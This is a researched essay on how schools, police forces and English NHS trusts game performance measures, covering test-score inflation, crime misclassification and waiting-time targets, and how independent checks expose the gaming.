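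Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010) found this pattern in Chicago, in a study that the NAS review describes. They compared pupils' scores before and after the city introduced its own accountability system in 1996, and before and after the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. Gains were largest towards the middle of the range, particularly in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. The top tenth gained little or nothing, and the bottom two-tenths made no progress or got worse. Randall Reback (2008) found a similar pattern in Texas. Teachers call pupils near the mark "bubble kids". In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) note some evidence that giving these pupils special attention is widespread, but consider its effect on achievement unclear.

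A school can also raise its average by keeping weak pupils away from the test. David Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006) compares the lengths of the suspensions that Florida schools gave to two pupils involved in the same incident. Schools suspended the weaker pupil for longer year-round, but the difference grew around the test, and only in tested grades. Because both pupils took part in the same incident, worse behaviour by weak pupils in the spring is unlikely to explain the increase.

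The choice of which pupils to test can affect the independent measure too. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP over time, while other states were including more of them. Even the modest gains on NAEP may therefore be somewhat overstated.

### Real gains under pressure

None of this means schools would have done better without the tests. The No Child Left Behind Act required every state to test pupils annually and penalise schools that missed their targets, but it let each state choose its own test and pass mark. Ho and Polikoff report that pass marks varied widely in difficulty when researchers mapped them onto the NAEP scale, so state pass rates are a poor measure of what the law achieved.

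Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob avoided this problem in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011) by using NAEP scores. They compared states that had already penalised schools for poor results before 2002, where the law changed less, with states where such penalties were new. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, with gains for both weak and strong pupils. They found some improvement in eighth-grade maths, especially among low achievers, and none in fourth-grade reading. Coaching for a state test should do little for NAEP scores, so pupils probably learned more maths. The estimate assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar paths.

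In 2001, Wales took pressure off secondary schools by ending its published tables of their exam results, while England continued to publish its own. *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability* (2013), by Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth, compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change. Welsh results fell behind by nearly two exam grades per pupil, though the quarter of schools that had ranked highest showed no effect.

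The Welsh study is good evidence that publicity affected what schools did, but weaker evidence about learning. It measured results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The English tables were based on these exams, so English schools had more reason than Welsh schools to coach pupils for them. The international PISA tests could have provided an independent check, but Wales did not have its own sample until 2006, so there is no earlier Welsh result for comparison.

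Publication alone has not always had such an effect. Ho and Polikoff cite early research in the United States that found school report cards without formal consequences did less good than systems with rewards and penalties. In England, however, parents could use the tables to choose a school, and funding largely followed the pupils. A poor public ranking can therefore lead to a substantial penalty even if no official imposes one.

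### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

Similar incentives had different results in two randomised experiments. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010) studied a programme that offered prizes to teachers in 50 of 100 primary schools. The prizes were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary and depended on the school's results in district exams, with schools penalised for pupils who did not sit them. More pupils took the exams, and scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The pupils' advantage did not last after the programme ended.

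In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) compared 200 schools that offered teachers bonuses with 100 that did not. The average bonus was about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They did better on both routine questions and questions that tested understanding. They were also ahead in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

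The incentives did not reduce teacher absence in India or Kenya, and teachers in both countries reported giving practice tests and extra classes. Practice tests are therefore not in themselves a sign of gaming. The gains in India look more genuine because they extended to unfamiliar questions and unrewarded subjects, while those in Kenya appeared only on the exams that determined the prizes. The same distinction applies when an AI developer trains a model on cases like those in a safety test.

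The design of the Indian scheme may explain part of the difference. Outsiders set and ran the tests, and bonuses depended on average improvement, so a teacher could gain by helping almost any pupil. But the two countries' schools, exams and teachers also differed, and two experiments are too few to show which difference mattered.

### State scores since 2009

State test scores still tend to rise faster than NAEP scores, but by less than the most notorious cases suggest. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most thorough comparison so far, covers maths and reading results from all 50 states and Washington, DC, between 2009 and 2024. On average, the change in a state's own scores exceeded the change in its NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Two older studies of fewer states found 0.08. If the recent gap accumulated for ten years, it would reach 0.25, the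 same as the gain from small classes in Tennessee. Some of the gap may reflect real learning of material that NAEP does not cover.

The state results are still informative. They tend to move in the same direction as NAEP, although estimates of the correlation range from about 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the period and on how much error the researchers assume in the state figures. NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, so much of the change it records over two years is noise. reardon and colleagues show that a state's own results, once statistically corrected for upward bias and other errors, can sometimes predict the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP scores do. However, they needed NAEP to estimate that bias.

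States also change their tests often, which makes inflation harder to trace. According to the NAS review, scores usually drop when a new test is introduced, then rise for several years as teachers get used to it. A new test also makes results harder to compare with earlier ones. Many states adopted new tests between 2013 and 2015, and only 17% of state results were comparable between those two years.

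## Police crime statistics

A second test can expose a school that has coached its pupils for the first one. Crime figures are seldom checked this way. In most cities, the police force responsible for reducing crime also decides what counts as a crime, and its commanders answer for the total.

### How a report becomes a statistic

Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, describe seven stages in producing a crime figure. A possible crime occurs, someone notices it, and that person tells the police. The police decide whether it was a crime and how to describe it, and sometimes a more senior officer reviews the description. The police then choose a statistical category and publish the total. Ideally, the total would change only when the number of events changes. But the police have discretion over whether to record an event and how to classify it, and they can later cancel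 a recorded crime if they decide it never happened.

The two researchers studied Washington, D.C., which Richard Nixon had proposed in 1968 as "a national laboratory" for fighting crime. At the time, the FBI's headline index counted larceny, or theft without force, only if the goods were worth $50 or more. Officers had to estimate the value of stolen property they could not see, and a valuation of $49 kept the theft out of the index. To downgrade a burglary, an officer had to ignore the break-in and then undervalue the goods. Robbery was harder to downgrade because the victim had been present, but in 1971 a newspaper found a police report that labelled a case simple larceny even though the victim said the robber had repeatedly punched him in the face.

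Seidman and Couzens concluded that police in Washington had responded to pressure from above by downgrading crimes. Campbell later cited their work as evidence that the main effect of Nixon's crackdown on crime had been to corrupt the crime figures.

More honest record-keeping can make crime appear to rise. When Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police, recorded larcenies rose from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000 after a change in bookkeeping. A chief who corrects the records may therefore look worse than one who leaves them alone.

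### Washington's missing check

In the early 1990s the New York police introduced Compstat, a management system that used up-to-date crime figures to direct patrols and hold commanders to account. Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of it in 2002. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) describes what happened to the checks on the department's crime figures.

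An officer writes a report, and a sergeant or lieutenant reviews it. Approved reports are counted in the department's daily public figures, which cover nine categories of serious crime. Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit also compared each report's classification with the officer's written account. The unit could send a report back, and one of its staff had the final say in disputes. It worked outside the patrol chain of command, so its reviewers did not answer to the commanders whose figures they were checking.

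The department disbanded the unit while changing its computer system and never set up a replacement unit, although written orders continued to assign the disbanded unit duties for more than a decade. In the current system, authorised users can change the offence on an approved report without getting a second approval or notifying the officer who wrote it. They can legitimately use this to correct data for the FBI. The software logs every edit, but nobody had the job of routinely reading the logs.

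### The inquiries of 2025 and 2026

Common Dreams, a news site, reports that a former Washington police sergeant sued in 2020, alleging that senior officials routinely misclassified serious crimes as lesser ones. In 2025 the department suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over similar allegations. That August President Trump took temporary control of the department, saying that violent crime was getting worse. The official figures showed it falling, so the dispute over record-keeping became one over whether the takeover was justified.

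Republicans on a congressional committee interviewed Pulliam's colleagues in all seven districts and one suspended commander. In House Oversight Committee Majority Staff's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), commanders describe briefings at which the police chief, Pamela Smith, berated people who brought her bad numbers. Some said she pushed for more use of "intermediate" charges, which the daily public figures leave out. One commander had reported a shooting that injured nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which the public figures include. A superior relayed the answer that it was endangerment with a firearm, which they omit. The staff concluded that such practices amounted to manipulation. Mayor Muriel Bowser replied, according to Newsday (2025), that 20 of the 22 long quotations criticising Smith's management came from only two people, and that the committee had not interviewed Smith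 or any assistant chief.

Five days later the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff published their own account of the same interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). It quotes several commanders who denied any pressure to downgrade crimes. One thought that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have counted as unlawful discharge, a lesser offence, so the new charge had made the classification more serious. The committee had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check either side's choice of quotations. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest, because the commander who described the argument over the shooting also said that crime was far below its 2023 level. Some cases could have been downgraded during a real fall in crime.

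The office of Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for Washington and a Trump appointee, went beyond interviews with commanders. Newsday reports that the office reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports, spoke to more than 50 witnesses and found that a "significant number" of reports had been misclassified. The Democratic staff point to a leaked draft that listed only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified that way. These numbers cover only two of the disputed categories. According to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, the same draft concluded that the department's statistics were likely inaccurate, and cited witnesses who said that deliberate downgrading went back years.

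Pirro argued that Trump had reduced crime by more than people thought, because crime had started from a higher level than the figures showed. That follows only if the figures became more accurate after the takeover. If officers kept understating crime, the later figures were also too low.

In spring 2026, the department's internal affairs investigators produced a 554-page report, which remains unpublished. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, and that 13 of the officers face possible dismissal. Some officials had altered dozens of reports and others hundreds. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, based partly on a copy of the internal report, says that investigators criticised Smith's treatment of her staff but did not find that she personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Smith,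 who resigned in December 2025, denies manipulating the figures. The disciplinary cases were still under way in July 2026, and none of the inquiries has led to criminal charges.

Bowser had asked the city's Inspector General for a less partisan view. The Inspector General's staff tested the department's controls but did not check whether its published figures were right. They conducted 30 interviews, accompanied patrols and examined 107 reports that supervisors had sent back. The software had let officers submit 66 of these with a blank or inadequate written account or with other required information missing. Interviewees also described supervisors who influenced classifications to fit the crime trend they wanted.

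One error came to light by chance. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record three calls under a single case number because the supervisor believed the calls were about the same event. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries. The Inspector General's staff heard that such cases were uncommon, but the department had no systematic way of finding them.

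The inquiries have not produced an agreed estimate of how far the city's totals were wrong. Few people doubt that violence fell. Recorded homicides dropped from 181 in 2024 to 125 with two weeks of 2025 remaining. Bowser also cited hospital data showing a 33% fall in firearm injuries over the first ten months of 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. The size of the drop in theft and less serious violence remains uncertain, because officers have more discretion over those categories.

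### The city's count and the FBI's count

The FBI publishes its own crime figures for Washington, and they differ from the city's even when nobody has made a mistake. For 2025, the city counted 126 homicides and the FBI counted 116. The Inspector General considers each count correct under the rules used to produce it.

| | City's public figures | FBI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | D.C. law | The FBI's own |
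| Unit | Incidents | Victims |
| Several offences in one incident | Only the most serious | Up to ten |
| Agencies included | City police only | Others too, such as transit police |
| Date used | When the police took the report | When the crime happened |

An attack with pepper spray may be a simple assault under D.C. law but an aggravated assault under the FBI's definitions. A gap between the totals under D.C. law and under the FBI's definitions is therefore not evidence of manipulation.

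Agreement between D.C.'s figures and the FBI's does not show that both are accurate, because the FBI's figures rely largely on the same police reports. If an officer describes an attack honestly but classifies it as a minor D.C. offence, the FBI's definitions may still place it in a serious category, but reclassifying reports cannot add a crime that nobody wrote down.

### Missing crimes in England and Wales

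HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, measured how often police failed to record reported crimes, a question the Washington inquiries left open. For *Crime-recording* (2014), inspectors examined 10,267 reports of crime across all 43 police forces, listening to recorded calls and checking whether a crime record followed. HMIC based its national estimate on a sample of 6,880 crimes that the police should have recorded.

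The inspectors estimated that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, give or take two percentage points, or more than 800,000 crimes a year. The proportion was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences, compared with 14% for criminal damage and 11% for burglary. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong, including 220 of the 1,077 that concerned rape.

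Classification was much better, with 96% of the records in the right category. A reviewer who only compared classifications with written accounts, as Washington's old unit did, would have missed most of the problem.

Washington's Inspector General recommended that the police department compare emergency calls with crime reports. The department declined, arguing that call operators are not trained in criminal law and that officers at the scene often reach a different conclusion. That is a good reason not to treat every difference as an error, but the English inspectors accounted for such differences by checking whether the recording rules required a crime record. The Inspector General has asked the department to reconsider.

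### Targets or poor practice

HMIC blamed the English failures mainly on weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. Inspectors reviewed 1,159 incidents that police should have recorded as crimes but did not. They attributed about half of these failures to inadequate supervision and 21% to ignorance of the rules. They attributed over a quarter to the police or the victim losing contact or interest, or to officers wrongly disbelieving the victim. In 34 of the 43 forces, frontline staff received no basic training in recording crime.

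These categories describe what went wrong better than they explain why. A supervisor who fails to correct the omission of a crime from the records may be careless, overworked or glad to see a lower total. The inspectors said they could not establish motives in every case.

HMIC inspectors found some direct evidence of pressure. In one force, an assistant chief constable worried about burglary and robbery numbers emailed staff telling them to investigate reports before recording them as crimes. In another, middle managers competed over crime figures and officers felt pressure to stay within targets. In an online survey answered by more than 17,000 police officers and staff, about a fifth of those involved in recording crime said they had been pressured in the previous six months not to record a crime. But the respondents chose to take part, and HMIC could not rule out that some people answered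 more than once. When inspectors followed up allegations that witnesses had made to a parliamentary committee, the few who responded provided no firm evidence.

The pattern across offences suggests that targets were not the main cause. The assistant chief constable wanted to reduce burglary and robbery, yet police nationally recorded burglary far more reliably than violence. The comparison is imperfect because burglary victims have reason to insist on a police record, which they often need for an insurance claim.

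Most of the errors also lowered the crime count, since inspectors found little sign of police recording too many crimes. This is consistent with deliberate suppression, but also with overwork, because leaving out a crime saves time. Poor practice probably accounted for most of the missing crimes, and targets for a smaller share that nobody can calculate. Targets may have mattered more by reducing the incentive to correct mistakes. Most forces did not act on problems that their own audits found, and those problems made crime look lower.

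Evidence from New York has a similar weakness. Mother Jones' *Just Like in “The Wire,” Real FBI Crime Stats Are “Juked”* (2012) describes a survey of 400 retired police commanders by the criminologists Eli Silverman and John Eterno, a retired New York police captain. The article compares their findings to a scene in the TV drama *The Wire* in which Baltimore's police leadership orders commanders to lower felony figures or lose their jobs.

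Retired commanders may speak more freely than serving ones, because their former bosses can no longer demote them. But a survey of them records memories and opinions, and several people may have been recalling the same notorious case. It can show that commanders knew of manipulation, but not what share of crimes it affected. After a whistleblower's disclosures, the New York police commissioned an outside review, which recommended stronger internal oversight.

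### Who should keep the record

Washington's Inspector General concluded from earlier research that "there is an inherent incentive to influence the numbers" when police are judged by the figures they record. People judged by a figure should therefore not be the ones who record it.

The English inspection gives this rule some support. Some forces had central offices that took crime reports directly from the public, and these recorded 98% of the crimes they should have. The figure was 81% for crimes that came through ordinary call-handling centres and 55% for those held on separate computer systems, mostly in specialist departments. The comparison is imperfect because specialist departments handle harder cases, such as suspected child abuse.

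Decisions to cancel recorded crimes show the same pattern. The forces that handled these best, particularly for rape, left them to a small group of independent experts, while the forces with the worst errors left them to people who were not independent of the investigation. Inspectors agreed with all 88 of the cancellations they reviewed in Staffordshire but only 39 of 88 in Hampshire, although samples from single forces were too small to give precise estimates.

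Washington is rebuilding its review function inside a new Office of Data Integrity and Analytics. The office will be independent of the district commanders but part of the police chief's executive office, and the mayor and the public judge the chief by the same crime totals. If the House majority is right that the pressure came from the chief, the reviewers could still face it under the new arrangement.

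### When police overstate crime

Police can also have reasons to make crime look worse. One Washington commander said the district would lose resources if it hid crime, because the chief would send them elsewhere. A force asking for a larger budget has a similar reason to report high numbers.

*Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026), a paper accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, models this problem as a game. An offender decides whether to commit a crime. An enforcer, such as a police force, decides how hard to work and what to report, and cares what others will infer from the report. The model has more than one equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which neither side gains by changing its own. The enforcer underreports crime in some circumstances and overreports it in others, depending on what it gains from the impression the report creates.

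Gibilisco and Horz also show that heavier penalties for manipulation can increase misreporting. One intuitive explanation is that readers trust a figure more when they know falsifying it is risky, which makes a false figure more valuable to anyone still willing to produce one. Heavier penalties are therefore not a safe substitute for independent checks.

They also show that changes in the share of crimes police record can distort estimates of a policy's effect. As an invented example, suppose people report 1,000 crimes in a year and the police record 90% of them, so the published total is 900. A new policy then cuts reported crimes by 10%, to 900. If pressure to show results also lowers the recording rate to 80%, the published total falls to 720, and the policy appears to have cut crime by 20%, twice its real effect. If the policy instead comes with an audit that raises the recording rate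 to 100%, the published total stays at 900 and the policy appears to have done nothing.

### Measures that are harder to bend

Homicide is difficult to hide or reclassify because there is usually a body, and doctors and relatives know about the death. Homicide counts can thus help check other crime figures. Police Magazine's *What's Really Going On With Crime Rates* (2013) treats a mismatch between homicides and recorded assaults in New Orleans as a warning sign. This is not proof, since the share of attacks that kill also depends on weapons and medical care.

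Homicide counts have the drawback of being small. If killings happen independently of one another, chance alone will typically move a yearly total of 126 by about 11 in either direction. Washington's fall of 55 in 2025 is too large to be chance. But an average police district in the city has only about 18 homicides a year, and chance will typically move that by about four, or nearly a quarter. Homicide counts can therefore show whether the city became safer, but they are a poor way to judge a district commander's performance in a single year.

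Victim surveys cover far more kinds of crime. Interviewers ask a sample of households about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported, so police recording decisions do not affect the answers. England and Wales have had such a survey since the early 1980s. According to the New Statesman, it found more than three times as many crimes as the police recorded in the 1980s and early 1990s, but only about twice as many by the early 2000s, after a change in how police recorded crime. A change in this ratio can reveal a change in recording that would look like a change in crime in the police figures alone. HMIC used the same comparison to show that recording continued to deteriorate after central government targets ended.

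Victim surveys miss homicide and rely on people's memories. They are also expensive to run in enough detail to judge local police. The survey in England and Wales covers about 35,000 households a year but still does not produce figures for individual forces. The best independent measure of crime is therefore unavailable at the local level, where commanders have the strongest reason to game the official statistics.

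## Hospital and ambulance waiting-time targets in England

Researchers have more ways to check the effects of waiting-time targets in the English National Health Service (NHS) than they have for most crime figures. Hospitals record deaths as well as waits, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar services under weaker pressure to meet targets. Researchers have used death records and comparisons with these countries to study whether patients benefited when English trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services, reported shorter waits.

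### Star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for English trusts, starting with hospitals. The rating drew on about 50 measures, but a small group of "key targets", mostly for waiting times, mattered most. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central oversight. A trust that failed its key targets got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job.

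*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes the public shaming of hospitals. In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, which sold more than three million copies, gave two pages to the bosses of "Britain's worst hospitals". Nurses at one zero-rated hospital demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

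Reported results improved quickly. Bevan and Hood cite official figures showing that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments in 2002. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the service. In 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Three years later, after reaching 75% had become a key target, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

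### Gaming with numbers

Ambulance response times vary, so a chart of them should tail off gradually past the eight-minute target. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found that at some trusts the count rose at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. Its inspectors fitted a line to the calls with recorded response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, extended it to the following minute, and compared the prediction with the actual count. Where far fewer calls appeared than the line predicted, staff had probably moved some of them under the target. The inspectors concluded that staff at about a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, which they attributed to rounding.

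Trusts also differed on which calls the target covered. Some classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to how fast an ambulance could get there, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

According to Bevan and Hamblin, the inspectors identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. Control-room staff there were still altering times up to three years later, including nearly 600 for life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The service had changed leaders at least twice in the meantime.

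Much of the gaming in hospitals changed how they used staff and handled patients. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances free for other emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

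In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists for planned care, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed a mistaken procedure, while others looked deliberate. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts the next year and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred at a hospital that met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an undercount.

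Patient surveys provided a rough second measure of A&E waits. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said they had, so the official figure looks too high. Two years earlier, the survey figure was 69%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they probably did so to a similar extent in both years, so the eight-point rise suggests that waits did get shorter.

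### What a met target can mean

Bevan and Hood argue that government by targets assumes both that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, which they call synecdoche, and that gaming will stay too small to matter.

The evidence from England gave little support to either assumption. On the first, one study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care. A scandal like the one at Bristol, where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, would not have lowered a hospital's rating. On the second, Bevan and Hood could not determine how many trusts gamed the targets, but the studies they cite found gaming at between 7% and 33% of trusts.

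A trust can therefore report that it has met its target despite three kinds of failure that central government cannot tell apart from success. In England, the eye department neglected patients whose appointments had no target, hospitals defeated the purpose of the A&E limit by keeping patients in ambulances, and control-room staff in Wiltshire altered the data.

The government could have found out more by checking the data behind the ratings, but nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and note that a suspicious observer might think it deliberate, since ministers also benefited from good results. Soviet officials had the same reason not to expose false reports. Bevan and Hood recommended systematic audits and less predictable monitoring. They compare such monitoring to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which are switched on.

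### Comparisons within the UK

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had waiting-time targets, but did not publish star ratings or tie the results to direct penalties. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, 10% of patients on the waiting list had waited that long, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

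The health services supplied all these figures themselves, and England's services had the most to gain from making them look good. Scotland's data were doubtful too, because its published statistics left out large numbers of waiting patients. English funding also rose sharply in this period, although Bevan and Hamblin cite research that found overall funding did not explain the differences between the four countries.

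Ambulances allow a closer comparison, because all four countries adopted a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. England and Wales both set it for 2001. Auditors found that if Wales had categorised calls as England did, its number of life-threatening calls would have changed by only 0.6%. England met the target on average from 2003. Wales missed it, lowered it to 65% and then to 60%, and missed those targets too, although its service spent more per head than rural services in England. Scotland's service reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time, and Northern Ireland's reached 51% in 2005–06.

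False times cannot explain most of this gap. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic "corrections" improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Services in London and East Anglia had improved their planning and management, and Essex had bought new vehicles and changed its staffing.

The improvement was mostly in what the ratings rewarded. The table shows how many English ambulance trusts met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the second.

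| Standard | Role in star ratings | 2000–01 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Some of this was intended, since a service should put life-threatening calls first. But staff alleged that some trusts moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time. That would raise the percentage while making rural patients wait longer.

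Bevan and Hamblin think damage to reputations drove the improvement. They cite an experiment by Judith Hibbard, which compared 24 Wisconsin hospitals that appeared in a published ranking with others that received their results privately or not at all. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers did not expect to lose patients, and later data showed no loss of market share. The English evidence is less clear, because chief executives there faced dismissal as well as embarrassment.

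This evidence does not show that faster ambulances saved lives. The government had predicted that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. Testing that prediction would have required outcome data, such as how often crews restarted a patient's heart, which the star ratings did not include.

### The four-hour target and deaths

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the four-hour A&E target affected patients, including how many died. They started from the jump in the number of patients who left A&E just before four hours, whether to go home, move to another hospital or be admitted to a ward.

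They used a method called bunching, which relies on the fact that four hours has no special medical meaning. Without a target, the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute period should change smoothly. Suppose the periods well away from four hours imply that 1,000 patients would normally leave between 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours, but 2,500 actually do. The extra 1,500 probably left earlier than they otherwise would have, and a matching shortage after four hours shows roughly how long they would have stayed. Researchers can then compare the treatment and deaths of patients in the affected range with what the same smooth pattern predicts. (The numbers here are invented.)

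Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target cut the time affected patients spent in A&E by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. The King's Fund, a health think tank, notes that staff might have avoided some of these admissions with more time to arrange alternatives. Yet mortality fell by 14%. The Independent reported this as up to 15,000 lives saved a year.

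The 14% figure depends on the smooth pattern accurately estimating how many patients would have died without the target, which nobody can observe directly. The reason deaths fell is also less certain. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that groups of patients with larger cuts in waiting time also had larger falls in mortality, while extra admissions showed no such relationship. This suggests that shorter waits were the cause, but a VoxEU column about the study acknowledges that the comparison between groups is not itself causal. A separate study of more than five million English patients is consistent with this explanation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

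On a chart, the bunching in A&E looks much like the spike in ambulance times, and both threshold effects suggest that staff were paying attention to the time limits. Altering an ambulance time does nothing for the patient, but a patient whom a doctor admits after 3 hours 55 minutes does leave A&E sooner. The doctor may have acted only to protect the hospital's figures, and may even have admitted someone who could have gone home. But if long stays in A&E are dangerous, shortening them saves lives regardless of the doctor's motive.

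A target can therefore be gamed and still do good, if much of the response is real work that helps. Gruber and colleagues could test this only because they had records of deaths, which were not part of the target.

### Mid Staffordshire

The best-known harm in care that the targets did not measure occurred at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, between about 2005 and 2009. Staff left patients without food, water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet. The trust was cutting staff to balance its budget while it applied for foundation status, a greater independence that the government granted only to trusts it considered well run. It won that status in 2008.

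Waiting-time targets contributed directly to some of the failures. The Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, reported in 2009 that the hospital had moved A&E doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat people with minor problems who were about to pass the four-hour limit. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2013 that the failure was "in part" the result of pursuing access targets, financial balance and foundation status at the expense of acceptable care. He also blamed a board that did not listen to patients and staff, and outside bodies that missed or failed to act on the warning signs.

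The targets cannot be the whole explanation, because every English hospital with an A&E department faced the four-hour limit and few failed as Stafford did. Stafford does show that good waiting-time results do little to protect patients on the wards. Francis considered it unsafe to infer any particular number of unnecessary deaths from the hospital's death statistics, although newspapers often said there had been hundreds. Deaths at Stafford therefore cannot be compared with the lives that the four-hour target may have saved elsewhere.

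### Paying to remove cases from waiting lists

A newer dispute concerns the waiting list for planned hospital care. The government has promised that by March 2029, 92% of cases on the list will have been waiting no more than 18 weeks, with an interim target of 65% for March 2026. According to the Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026), the NHS narrowly met the interim target, reaching 65.3%, up from 59.8% a year earlier.

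During that year NHS England, which runs the service, paid for extra "validation" of the list, which means checking whether each case still belongs there. Staff may find duplicates, people who have already had private treatment, or people who no longer need treatment. Removing these cases makes the list more accurate. Validation becomes gaming when trusts remove patients who still need care.

The payment was £33 for each additional "clock stop", the event that ends a recorded wait, above an agreed baseline. The opposition health spokesman Stuart Andrew (2026) compiled ministers' answers to 26 questions from MPs, which put the total at £32.5 million for 2025–26. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 clock stops. The Trust the Evidence blog post *Waiting times* gives a figure of 567,000 removals for the first six months, close to the number of clock stops that payments for that period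 would cover. But a clock also stops when treatment begins, so these figures do not show how many patients left the list without care. Ministers estimated that a validation drive in spring 2025 led to about 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier, but said they held no central count of removals through validation.

Analysts have therefore calculated "unreported removals" by subtraction. Suppose a list starts the month with 1,000 cases, 200 are added and 170 are reported as completed. It should end with 1,030. If it ends with 990, then 40 cases have left without being counted as completed.

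Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that such removals averaged about 245,000 a month over the two years to March 2025. In May 2025 the NHS completed only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals, yet the list shrank. They concluded that reported care was not enough to explain the fall, and that outsiders could not tell what the removals represented.

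Many of the removals were probably legitimate. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) reports that unreported removals averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021, so the practice did not begin with the payments. Many unreported removals occur because a hospital records a completed case too late for the monthly deadline. NHS England linked the unreported removals to other hospital records and found that at least 73% involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of reported completions. Most of these patients had therefore been seen at some point, but they may not have received the treatment they were waiting for.

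Ministers' defence of the figures was also too generous. In a written answer to Parliament, *NHS* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth said that 21.8 million cases left the list in 2025–26, of which 18.6 million were completed and 3.18 million were unreported removals. A government spokesperson, quoted in Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, said that more than 85% of removals resulted from "direct care". But a case also counts as completed if the patient declined treatment or died. NHS England's records for 2025 show that treatment had started in only 50% of reported completions, while 29% ended in a decision not to treat.

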